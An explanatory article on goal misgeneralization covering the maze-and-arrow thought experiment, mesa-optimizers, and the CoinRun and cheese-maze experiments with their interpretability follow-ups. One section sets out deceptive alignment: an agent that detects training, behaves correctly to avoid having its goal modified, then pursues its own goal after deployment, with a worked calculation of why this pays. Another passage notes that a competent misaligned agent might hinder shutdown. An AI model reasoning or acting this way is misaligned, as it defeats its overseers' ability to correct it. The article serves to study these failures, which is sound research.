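# The maze example of a learned proxy goal: seeking the marker instead of the exit

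## The red door and the green arrow: what the example says

The maze example is a thought experiment in AI safety research about what goal a trained system learns. A designer trains an agent to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a marker stands at the exit. The agent becomes good at the task. Nobody can tell from its training record whether it has learned to go to the exit or to the marker, since both are on the same square. The two goals lead to different behavior only when somebody puts the marker elsewhere. Researchers use the example to illustrate a more general worry that a system can train on a correct measure of success and still learn to pursue the wrong goal competently.

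The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take actions in an environment to maximize a given reward (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agent makes many attempts, and after each batch a training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

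Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The base objective is whatever training scores the agent on, here reaching the exit. An optimizer, in the paper's sense, is a system that searches internally through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on some objective represented inside it. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. It may find a model that is also an optimizer, such as one that takes in the whole maze, tries out routes internally and picks the route that ends in the right place. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa*, "below", is used as the opposite of *meta*, "above"). The objective it searches by is its mesa-objective, which training shapes but nobody writes down.

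The behavioral objective is the goal an agent appears to pursue, judged from its behavior alone. A bottle cap has a trivial one, since it reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search for anything. The paper's maze example was meant to describe a mesa-optimizer, though researchers disagree about whether the example needs an agent that searches internally.

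### Two versions

In the June 2019 paper's version, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. The base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, is 1 if the agent reached a door and 0 otherwise. A second objective, $O_{\text{alt}}$, is 1 if the agent reached something red and 0 otherwise. The two are equivalent on the training mazes. In the test maze, the doors are blue and there are also red objects that are not doors. An agent that reliably finds the blue door is robustly aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective matches the base objective in both familiar and new situations. An agent that reliably finds the red objects is pseudo-aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective matches the base objective on the training data but not in general. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that the agent might also fail to generalize at all.

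The green arrow comes from a different text, a forum post that Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, published on 23 September 2019 to propose an experiment. In the post, the agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. It is then tested on a larger maze where the arrow is not at the end. Hubinger described this version again in a February 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, and gave three possible outcomes. The agent may be unable to navigate the larger mazes and get nowhere in particular. It may navigate them successfully and go to the end, as its designer intended. Or it may navigate them just as well but go to the arrow.

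Later writers call the first of these a capability generalization failure and the last goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations after training with a correct reward. *2-D Robustness*, a short companion note by one of the paper's co-authors, places the two failures on separate axes, one for capability and one for alignment. Its author suggests that for some systems, being totally confused in a new situation may be preferable to competently pursuing the wrong goal, since a competent agent might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down.

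An invented example of the arrow version has 1,000 training mazes with the arrow at the exit and 1,000 larger test mazes with the arrow in a dead end away from the exit. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. Each agent stops when it reaches its goal or runs out of time.

| Agent | Reward in training | Reward in the test | Test mazes in which it reaches the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit-seeker | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
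| Arrow-seeker | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent that solves only small mazes | 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 |

Every row has the same entry in the training column. The test reward is different for the exit-seeker, but it is the same for the arrow-seeker and the lost agent, so an experimenter has to look at where the agent went to tell those two apart.

### Why training cannot choose between the two agents

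Hubinger and colleagues compress the relation between the two objectives into two lines:

$$\theta^{*} = \operatorname{arg\,max}_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big], \quad \text{where}$$

$$\pi_{\theta} = \operatorname{arg\,max}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters and $\pi$ for a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and "arg max" means the choice that maximizes the quantity after it. In the second line, an agent with parameters $\theta$ has some mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ and follows the policy that does best by it. In the first line, training selects the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line, so it affects training only through the policy it produces.

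In the maze example, one setting of the parameters gives an agent that searches for routes to the exit, and another gives an agent that searches for routes to the arrow. In every training maze, the best route to the exit is also the best route to the arrow, so the two agents make the same moves and both average 1, the maximum score. They therefore tie for the maximum in the first line, and adding more mazes of the same kind would not break the tie. The formula assumes that each agent finds the best policy for its goal, which real agents do not quite do, but an exit-seeker and an arrow-seeker that fell equally short would also tie, at a slightly lower score.

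Behavior in the training mazes does not determine which agent training produces, so Hubinger concluded in the AXRP interview that inductive biases must. An inductive bias is the tendency of a model and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. He thinks a researcher who wants to predict the outcome therefore has to ask what kinds of internal mechanisms those biases favor.

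### What kind of proxy the arrow is

The arrow is a proxy goal. Pursuing it requires nearly the same behavior as pursuing the intended goal in training, but not in some other situations. Hubinger and colleagues use the term proxy alignment, one of several kinds of pseudo-alignment, for cases where a mesa-optimizer's objective is a proxy for the base objective. They explain it with a causal graph whose nodes are attributes of the task and whose links run from causes to effects. Proxy alignment requires some node $X$ that, in training, raises both the mesa-optimizer's objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, and the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$.

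If $X$ is the mesa-objective itself, the case is side-effect alignment. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust back and sweep again. If $X$ is the base objective, the case is instrumental alignment. In this example, the robot's mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest dust to get is on the floor, so the robot cleans floors. Later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. In the general form, $X$ is a third thing that the agent brings about for the sake of its mesa-objective and that also raises the base objective.

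The instrumental example is less clear than it looks. When Hubinger repeated it in his September 2019 post, with a dustpan, a reader objected that putting dirt in the pan makes the room clean, not the other way round. The objection seems fair, because vacuuming a floor both cleans it and fills the bag, which looks more like a common cause than like cleanliness producing dust in a bag.

Hubinger and colleagues do not sort the maze example into these forms, but the common-cause form fits it best. Stepping onto the last square of a training maze brings the agent to both the exit and the arrow. Neither arrival causes the other, since the agent would still be at the exit if the arrow were erased, and still at the arrow if the exit were bricked up. So $X$ is arrival at that square. With the red door, $X$ is arrival at an object that is both red and a door. The side-effect label fits no better than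 the instrumental one, because an agent that heads for the arrow reaches the exit as a by-product, and an agent that heads for the exit reaches the arrow as a by-product.

Hubinger expected side-effect failures to show up in existing systems before instrumental ones, because an instrumentally aligned agent has to plan further ahead. An arrow-seeker only has to plan a route to the arrow, so by the same reasoning it should be among the easier failures to produce in experiments.

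### Why expect a proxy at all

A tie could still break the right way every time. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it will, all theoretical.

The paper first argues from the number of possible objectives. If the training data do not distinguish between many different objectives, only one of which is intended, then most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. This argument is weak on its own because training does not pick objectives at random, and a strong enough bias towards the intended goal would outweigh any number of other objectives. It also has to be shown that the biases do not favor the intended goal, and the paper gives two arguments for this.

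One reason training may favor a proxy is that it saves the agent computation. An agent that aims directly at the base objective has to work out, while it is running, which features of its surroundings bear on that objective. If training builds a good proxy into the mesa-objective, the agent can use that computation for planning instead. "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this with evolution, which selects for the spread of genes but produced humans who care about food and pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than simply disliking pain. The saving depends on a fairly stable relation between the proxy and the base objective, and in the training mazes the arrow always marks the exit.

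The other is about simplicity. Many proxies fit the data, so some of them probably take less information to specify than the base objective does, and training methods tend to produce simple solutions. This favors a proxy most when it is directly visible in the agent's input. A green arrow is a patch of color, while an exit may be defined more abstractly by the maze's layout, depending on how the designer draws it. If the exit always lay in the same corner, "go to that corner" might be simpler than either goal. In his post, Hubinger presented the bias toward simple and easily optimized proxies as a hypothesis, which the experiment was partly meant to test.

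The authors also suggest that an agent may learn to pursue a proxy first, even if it does not keep pursuing it. An agent that pursues a proxy needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy. An agent that uses the same proxy to pursue the base objective also needs a model of how the proxy affects that objective. Training improves an agent in small local steps, so it would probably produce the first kind of agent earlier, because that agent needs only the first model.

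The paper gives another case that is in a way worse than the maze, because it shows that data can suffice to identify the right goal and still fail to produce an agent that has it. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. In the maze, the agent reaches the arrow and the exit at the same moment, so nothing in the data separates the two goals. Here the reward arrives ten seconds after the press, when the lamp comes on, so a careful observer could work out that the reward depends on the lamp. But training selects agents by their output, and these two agents produce the same output.

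### Is the example trivial, or ambiguous?

Hubinger raised the first difficulty himself. If an experimenter deliberately makes two rewards identical on the training data, it should not be very surprising when the agent generalizes according to the wrong one. He thought this observation already captured much of the problem, but he wanted a demonstration in an environment natural enough to show that the problem also occurs outside artificial set-ups.

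Later theory partly answers this worry by showing that the two goals do not have to coincide exactly. Suppose that one of the 1,000 training mazes is a distinguishing level, a maze in which pursuing the proxy goal loses reward. The arrow-seeker now averages 0.999, and a training process that stops slightly short of perfection may well not correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when distinguishing situations are rare enough, training that approximately maximizes average reward is susceptible to goal misgeneralization. Near-coincidences between a goal and its proxies are presumably much more common outside the laboratory than perfect ones, but the proof does not establish how often they occur in real training, which is an empirical question.

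The second difficulty came from a reader of the post who liked the example but, on seeing the large maze, was unsure what the agent was supposed to do. Perhaps the arrow was the goal and the exit was the proxy. A partial answer is that the designer wrote the reward for reaching the exit, so the agent gets 0 at a misplaced arrow, whatever an onlooker might guess. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related point that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the designers specify their goal perfectly.

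A designer who wanted the agent to seek the arrow, and wrote a reward for that, would have produced exactly the same rewards in the same training mazes. The actual reward function is correct only because of how it scores mazes that the agent never saw. The arrow-seeker therefore did not misread its training, which supported both readings equally. Its behavior is an error only relative to an intention that the training mazes did not convey.

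### What Rohin Shah expected

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had written a similar proposal at about the same time. He replied to Hubinger's post with predictions about an agent built on a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. If the experimenter changed only the arrow's position, Shah thought the agent would more likely than not stay competent and go to either the exit or the arrow. If the experimenter also made the maze larger, he thought complete failure was more likely than not, though he added that much would depend on how the maze was input to the network.

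Hubinger's version changes the difficulty of the mazes and moves the marker at the same time. If Shah was right, the agents would mostly have got lost if anyone had run it as written, and we would have learned nothing about their goals. It would be more sensible to keep the difficulty fixed and move only the marker.

The two also wanted different things from an experiment. Hubinger hoped to measure which proxies networks tend to learn. Shah was less interested in that. He thought there were so many possible behavioral objectives that ordinary training would almost inevitably lead to a wrong one, and he didn't think it would be especially helpful to know which. He preferred a demonstration that would convince machine learning researchers, in something as realistic as the video game Minecraft. Langosco and colleagues published the first experimental demonstration in 2021, using simpler games.

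### The arrow-seeker that goes to the exit

An obvious remedy is to train on mazes where the arrow is away from the exit. An ordinary arrow-seeker would lose reward there, and training would change it. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger described an arrow-seeker for which this remedy fails. The agent still has the arrow as its goal, but it has worked out that it is in training and that training favors agents that go to the exit. If it goes to the arrow now, training will modify it so that it stops pursuing arrows. So it goes to the exit, keeps its goal, and turns to the arrow after deployment, when nobody corrects it. Hubinger and colleagues named this deceptive alignment in 2019 and classed it as a form of instrumental proxy alignment, because the agent pursues the base objective as a means to its own.

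Their paper uses a small calculation to show why such behavior could benefit an agent. The agent moves on a three-by-three grid for five episodes, the first two of which are training. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, its goal survives and it can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that wants to reach B as often as possible therefore begins by going to A.

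The calculation assumes that the agent knows all this. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues say that deceptive alignment requires the agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next update of its parameters, to have some model of the objective it is being selected for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. The plain arrow-seeker needs none of that. It goes to the exit in training because the arrow is there. The deceptive agent would go to the exit wherever the arrow was, so it would score perfectly even on 1,000 training mazes with misplaced arrows.

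## CoinRun: an agent that runs past the coin

A training set in which two things always coincide is enough to produce a plain arrow-seeker. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such a set in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. The agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin had always been during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it.

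### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for the coin, and a level ends when the character gets it, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

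Agents that trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and agents that met a new level every time did best. But the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, with the coin at the far right in both. An agent that ignored the coin and ran right could have had a perfect score on this test of generalization.

### Moving the coin

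Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games, where the coin is worth 10 points. They trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents' neural networks worked from the screen's pixels and had no memory. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers placed it randomly somewhere the character could reach. The obstacles were the same kind as in training, so an agent had little reason to get lost.

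The agent's capabilities generalized to the new levels, but its goal did not. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, yet it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This behavior was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

### Why the experiment needs an invisible coin

An agent that runs to the right through a level will bump into many coins by accident, so its score alone does not show whether it was seeking them. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would get the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Such an agent is just as good at staying alive but cannot aim for the coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when no training level had a displaced coin, so the coin may have had some influence on where the agent went.

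In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found less evidence that the coin influenced the agent. Over 1,000 episodes, their agent earned nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or not.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often an agent collects the coin by accident. Their standard agent collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it in 55.50%. The baseline is a cruder control than the invisible coin because it does nothing to avoid monsters or lava. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent surviving longer and so passing more coins. In one level, they saw the agent jump up and down against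 the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

### A little variety in training

Training on some levels where the proxy and the goal are in different places, the remedy suggested by the plain arrow-seeker, worked well in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20% of levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved goal generalization, and higher percentages improved it further. A reader of the 2021 results estimated from the graph that 2% had cut the rate of goal misgeneralization to about a third.

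The incentive behind this change was small. If running right collects about 55% of displaced coins by accident, as in the baseline of Armstrong and colleagues, then an agent that ignored coins would lose the reward in about 0.9% of its training levels when 2% of levels have displaced coins. Distinguishing levels can evidently be uncommon and still change what an agent learns, although *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that there is a point at which they become too rare.

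Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position differently, spreading it over the rightmost 20% of the level during training. In the test, their agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including the left-hand four fifths, where it had never encountered one. This is good evidence that it had learned something about coins, since remembering where coins had appeared in training would not have helped it find these.

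Random coins may also have a drawback. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins went up. The reader guessed that a few random coins teach an agent that running right is not enough, without giving it the skill to do anything better. Coin-seeking may also be harder than running right. The published paper counts these capability failures on levels like those used in training, where most coins are still at the end, so awkwardly placed coins could explain only part of an increase there.

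### Moving right, or going to the wall?

The agent goes to the end of the level, but it may have learned either to move right or to head for the tall wall that was always next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues ran two tests to tell these apart, and the answer depended on which part of the agent they examined.

PPO trains an actor and a critic, which share the layers that process the image. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates the future reward from the agent's current situation, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic's estimates.

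To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues collected its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, though the researchers caution that the maps do not rule out some role for the coin.

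To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through. It reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, then fell as the actor kept going.

So the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Training could not have exposed the difference, because the agent could not get past the wall. Even a critic that had learned the true value of every situation would not guarantee a correct actor, since the actor could still have learned a rule that agreed with the critic only in training.

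### A model that had seemed to value the coin

Some earlier evidence pointed the other way. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied the inner workings of a CoinRun model from OpenAI. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a network's output, and built an interface that shows which objects raise or lower the model's prediction of success. The coin seemed to raise that prediction, and one of the model's internal features seemed to detect coins.

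The researchers who ran the displaced-coin experiment also tried it on this model. Like theirs, it ran right and got the coin only when it happened to bump into it. When they applied the same attribution tools to levels with displaced coins, the coin generally no longer counted in the model's favor, and no feature responded to coins independently of their surroundings. Several features responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws or colored ground, so the model was probably sensitive to coins in some way.

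The original analysis could easily have been right about the images it covered. The coin was always next to the wall in those images, so a model that assigns high value to coins and one that assigns high value to the ends of levels would both assign high value to that corner of the screen. Looking inside a network can't distinguish between the two if the coin is next to the wall in every image examined.

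### Two attempts at a remedy

To randomize the coin's position in training, a designer must already know that coins may appear elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues wanted an agent that could correct its goal later, without being told its reward in the new levels. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), is proprietary, but the paper describes the steps. The agent first trains as usual. It then explores 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compares these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two hypotheses about the reward. In CoinRun they amounted to "get to the right" and "get the coin". A person looks at one typical image for each hypothesis and picks the correct hypothesis. The agent then trains for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, with the chosen hypothesis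 as its reward. A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two hypothesized rewards.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper's full title says that this solves goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. That seems too strong, since the best agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement. That is true of the last column, but the improvement in the middle column is much less impressive. They do show the ACE agent turning back for a coin that the standard agent left behind, so the ACE agent's goal had changed at least in part. The method also needs images of the new situation before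 the agent has to perform in it. Those images must show the coin and the end of the level in different places, so a designer who has them has already anticipated most of the problem.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried letting the agent ask for help. Their ordinary CoinRun agent could hand over its next move to an expert agent that had trained on displaced coins. In one set of methods, it asked when it was uncertain, for example when no action had a high probability, and all of these methods improved its score. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin.

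Trinh and colleagues interpret this as the agent realizing that there was no coin at the end. But the behavior may simply be a response to an unfamiliar situation. The agent had never stood at the wall without a coin, because in training the level ended as soon as the character touched the coin.

A detector for unusual images did better than the uncertainty methods. Asking the expert for help at random moments did about as well as the detector, and clearly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. The benefit seems to have come mainly from having an expert steer some of the time, especially early in the level, and hardly at all from the agent detecting that something was wrong.

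To find out whether better timing was possible, the experimenters trained two helpers directly on the displaced-coin levels to decide when to call the expert. The helper that saw the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that saw only the ordinary agent's internal representation of the screen called 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to call near ledges, where many coins lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

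This inference is indirect. Asking at ledges was a good strategy, so a helper could have learned it even if a faint trace of the coin was available. An earlier layer of the network might also hold information that later layers discard. If the inference is right, though, the coin would play no part in the agent's decisions, so the agent would not be weighing it against the end of the level.

More recent experiments mostly use mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses them to test a training method against the problem, and Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use them to predict an agent's goals from its training history. CoinRun remains a standard illustration, for instance in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The CoinRun numbers come from small networks, each of which Langosco and colleagues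 could train in about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and from levels that experimenters altered to produce the failure, so they don't indicate how often larger systems learn the wrong goal.

### How the failure got its name

The 2021 version of the CoinRun paper called the failure an "objective robustness failure", a term Hubinger had used in 2020, meaning that the agent's capabilities are robust to a change of situation but its objective is not. Rohin Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it for the 2022 version. They wanted to avoid having two names for one phenomenon and to prevent confusion with reward misspecification, in which the designer writes down the wrong reward.

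The agent's score distinguishes the two problems. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but still scores well because the reward is faulty, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on the same reward it trained on.

Shah and colleagues tightened the definition by also requiring that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Provisionally, this means that a little further training would get it to do so. CoinRun probably qualifies, because the ACE agent's extra training lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in a standard run, and raised the share of coins collected from 59% to 72%.

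Neither definition requires a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate one, and nothing in the CoinRun tests suggests that the agent plans a route. The agent's behavioral objective is to move right, though some people will prefer to call that a habit.

### The coin is not the arrow

CoinRun reverses the roles in the arrow maze, where the place is the goal and the visible marker is the proxy. In CoinRun, the visible coin was the goal, but the agent learned to head for a place, or more precisely, in a direction.

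One benefit of the reversal is that the agent's intended goal is probably obvious, since people who have played this sort of game know that coins are for collecting.

The reversal makes no difference to the general pattern, since the agent still learned an unintended goal and pursued it competently. But Hubinger and colleagues also argued that training favors proxies that are directly visible in the agent's input. CoinRun doesn't support the arrow example on that point, because the coin was both directly visible and the intended goal, and the agent still did not learn to seek it.

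In 2021, the experimenters attributed the behavior to "move right" being a very simple pattern of actions. An agent can follow it without finding anything on the screen except the next obstacle. Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin also takes up very few pixels. So a preference for simple goals may well have led the agent to learn a direction rather than an object, since the direction is simpler.

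When the exit's location varies from maze to maze, no single direction leads to it, so an agent has to look for either the exit or the arrow. The CoinRun result doesn't show which of the two an agent would learn to seek, but it does suggest that if the exit were always in the same corner, the agent might ignore the arrow and go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues tried almost exactly that, with a piece of cheese in the corner of a maze.

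## Cheese in the corner: a mouse that goes where the cheese used to be

In Maze, another of the Procgen games, a mouse starts at the bottom left and has to find a piece of cheese. The original game puts the cheese on a random square. To try out Hubinger's proposal, Langosco and colleagues put it in the upper right corner of every training maze and on a random square in the tests. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

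The mouse must navigate branching corridors, so this example is closer to the arrow maze than CoinRun was, although, as in CoinRun, the visible object is the goal and the place is the proxy. Only the cheese moves between training and testing, which avoids the complete failure that Shah thought likely in Hubinger's larger mazes. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. A mouse heading for the corner will rarely come across the cheese by accident unless it lies on that route, whereas a CoinRun agent bumps into more than half of the displaced coins.

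### When the cheese is only roughly in the corner

Langosco and colleagues then made the corner a less reliable guide by placing the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right. They varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares, in mazes up to 25 squares wide. As the region grew, the agents earned more reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the exact corner is an imperfect proxy in any region wider than one square.

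In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined fifteen of these agents, with training regions 1 to 15 squares wide. The two with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five squares. The agent trained with a five-by-five region reached the cheese in 71.4% of test mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and off the route to the corner. All thirteen agents with regions at least 3 squares wide were more likely to reach the cheese when it was closer to the corner, even after allowing for how far out of its way the mouse had to go.

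The proxy's persistence is less surprising if the agents learned to head for the upper right and take the cheese once it was close. That strategy finds the cheese anywhere in the region, so a wider region penalizes going to the exact corner but still permits this slightly more complicated proxy. In CoinRun, placing coins randomly in only 2% of levels made a large difference, perhaps because those coins could be anywhere, so no rule about the end of the level would find them all.

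That cannot be the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with coins in the last fifth of each level, and it still learned to collect them everywhere. A five-square region also spans a fifth of the largest maze's width, yet the mouse often left the cheese behind. One difference is that a CoinRun agent passes near most coins anyway, while the mouse has to leave its route and come back.

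### Subtracting the cheese

Researchers have studied the internals of the agent with the five-by-five region more closely than those of the other agents. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) first described the work in a forum post with the same title as the later paper. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image in small overlapping patches. It has no memory and computes each move from a picture of the whole maze. About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations (intermediate values), arranged in 128 grids called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a position in the maze.

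Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether they could make the mouse ignore the cheese without retraining it. They went through four steps:

1. They put the mouse at the start of a maze containing cheese, ran the network once and recorded the activations at the halfway layer.
2. They removed the cheese, changed nothing else, and recorded the activations again.
3. They subtracted the second set from the first and called the difference the "cheese vector".
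4. They put the cheese back and let the mouse run. At every move, they subtracted the cheese vector from the activations at that layer, then let the network finish its computation.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector would be (1, 1). If the activations later in the run were (4, 2), the rest of the network would receive (3, 1) instead.

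In general, let $A(m, c, x)$ be the activations in maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$. Let $s$ be the starting square and $\varnothing$ mean that there is no cheese. The modified activations are

$$A'(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) - \big[A(m, c, s) - A(m, \varnothing, s)\big].$$

At the start, $x = s$ and the right-hand side reduces to $A(m, \varnothing, s)$, so the network must act as if there were no cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the terms no longer cancel, and the subtraction is not guaranteed to work.

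After the subtraction, the mouse usually ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Over 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse substantially less likely to turn towards the cheese at the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect was not just general damage. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing.

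Peli Grietzer, one of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one place in the picture. This would explain why adding the vector has no effect, since the network already detects the cheese. It also fits the finding that a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. In many mazes, with a few exceptions, the modified agent behaved just as the ordinary agent did with no cheese present. So the subtraction probably made the mouse more or less blind to the cheese without changing whatever would have drawn it there.

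The team also found eleven channels whose activations follow the cheese around the maze. Setting a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to 5.5 often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, although this worked less well far from the route to the top right. A reader of the post asked why this channel should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. Another commenter replied that a motivation must be made of such parts, and that anything that draws the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese is part of it. The result of the edit is consistent with both descriptions, because the mouse should go to the false location under either one.

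### One goal or several?

Hiding the cheese changed the agent's behavior, but the agent also walked past the cheese, so neither the corner nor the cheese was its only goal. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one prevails.

They tested this on about 5,000 mazes with a decision square. Always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was close to the top-right corner, or close to the decision square, measured either in steps or in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is unexpected because the mouse cannot walk through walls, so an agent that planned only by length of route would ignore it. But the evidence for this effect is modest,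 because leaving straight-line distance out of the model lowered its accuracy only to 81.7%.

In some mazes the mouse settles somewhere other than the cheese or the corner, so Turner and colleagues say that its goals are not simply a combination of the two. They also built a "top-right vector", and adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. When they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects, which suggests that the two pulls depend on partly separate mechanisms.

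One could still describe the mouse's behavior with a single goal, such as valuing cheese more the closer it is to the corner, but a goal adjusted to fit every choice the mouse makes would add little to a list of those choices. The training mazes also did little to push the network toward a single goal. Heading for the upper right and heading for the cheese took the mouse to nearly the same place, so it rarely had to choose between them.

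In the arrow maze, too, agents with different goals would do perfectly in training. One might seek the exit, another the arrow, and a third whichever of the two is closer. In the test, the third would sometimes look aligned and sometimes not. The fixed-corner agent is a clearer example of a learned proxy goal, since it kept going to the corner wherever the cheese was.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined a later stage of the computation, the last convolutional layer, where many channels have a simple meaning such as "go up" or "go right". These channels direct the mouse to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region, but often direct the mouse to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. So the network can register the cheese's position at the halfway layer and still compute a move towards the corner.

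### Does the agent have to search?

None of this shows that the mouse compares possible routes. Hubinger's 2019 proposal held that an agent must search internally to have an objective that can fail to generalize. Shah disagreed in his reply because he thought an agent could learn rules of thumb that do not look like search and still work in new situations. One could then infer a behavioral objective by treating the agent as if it had goals.

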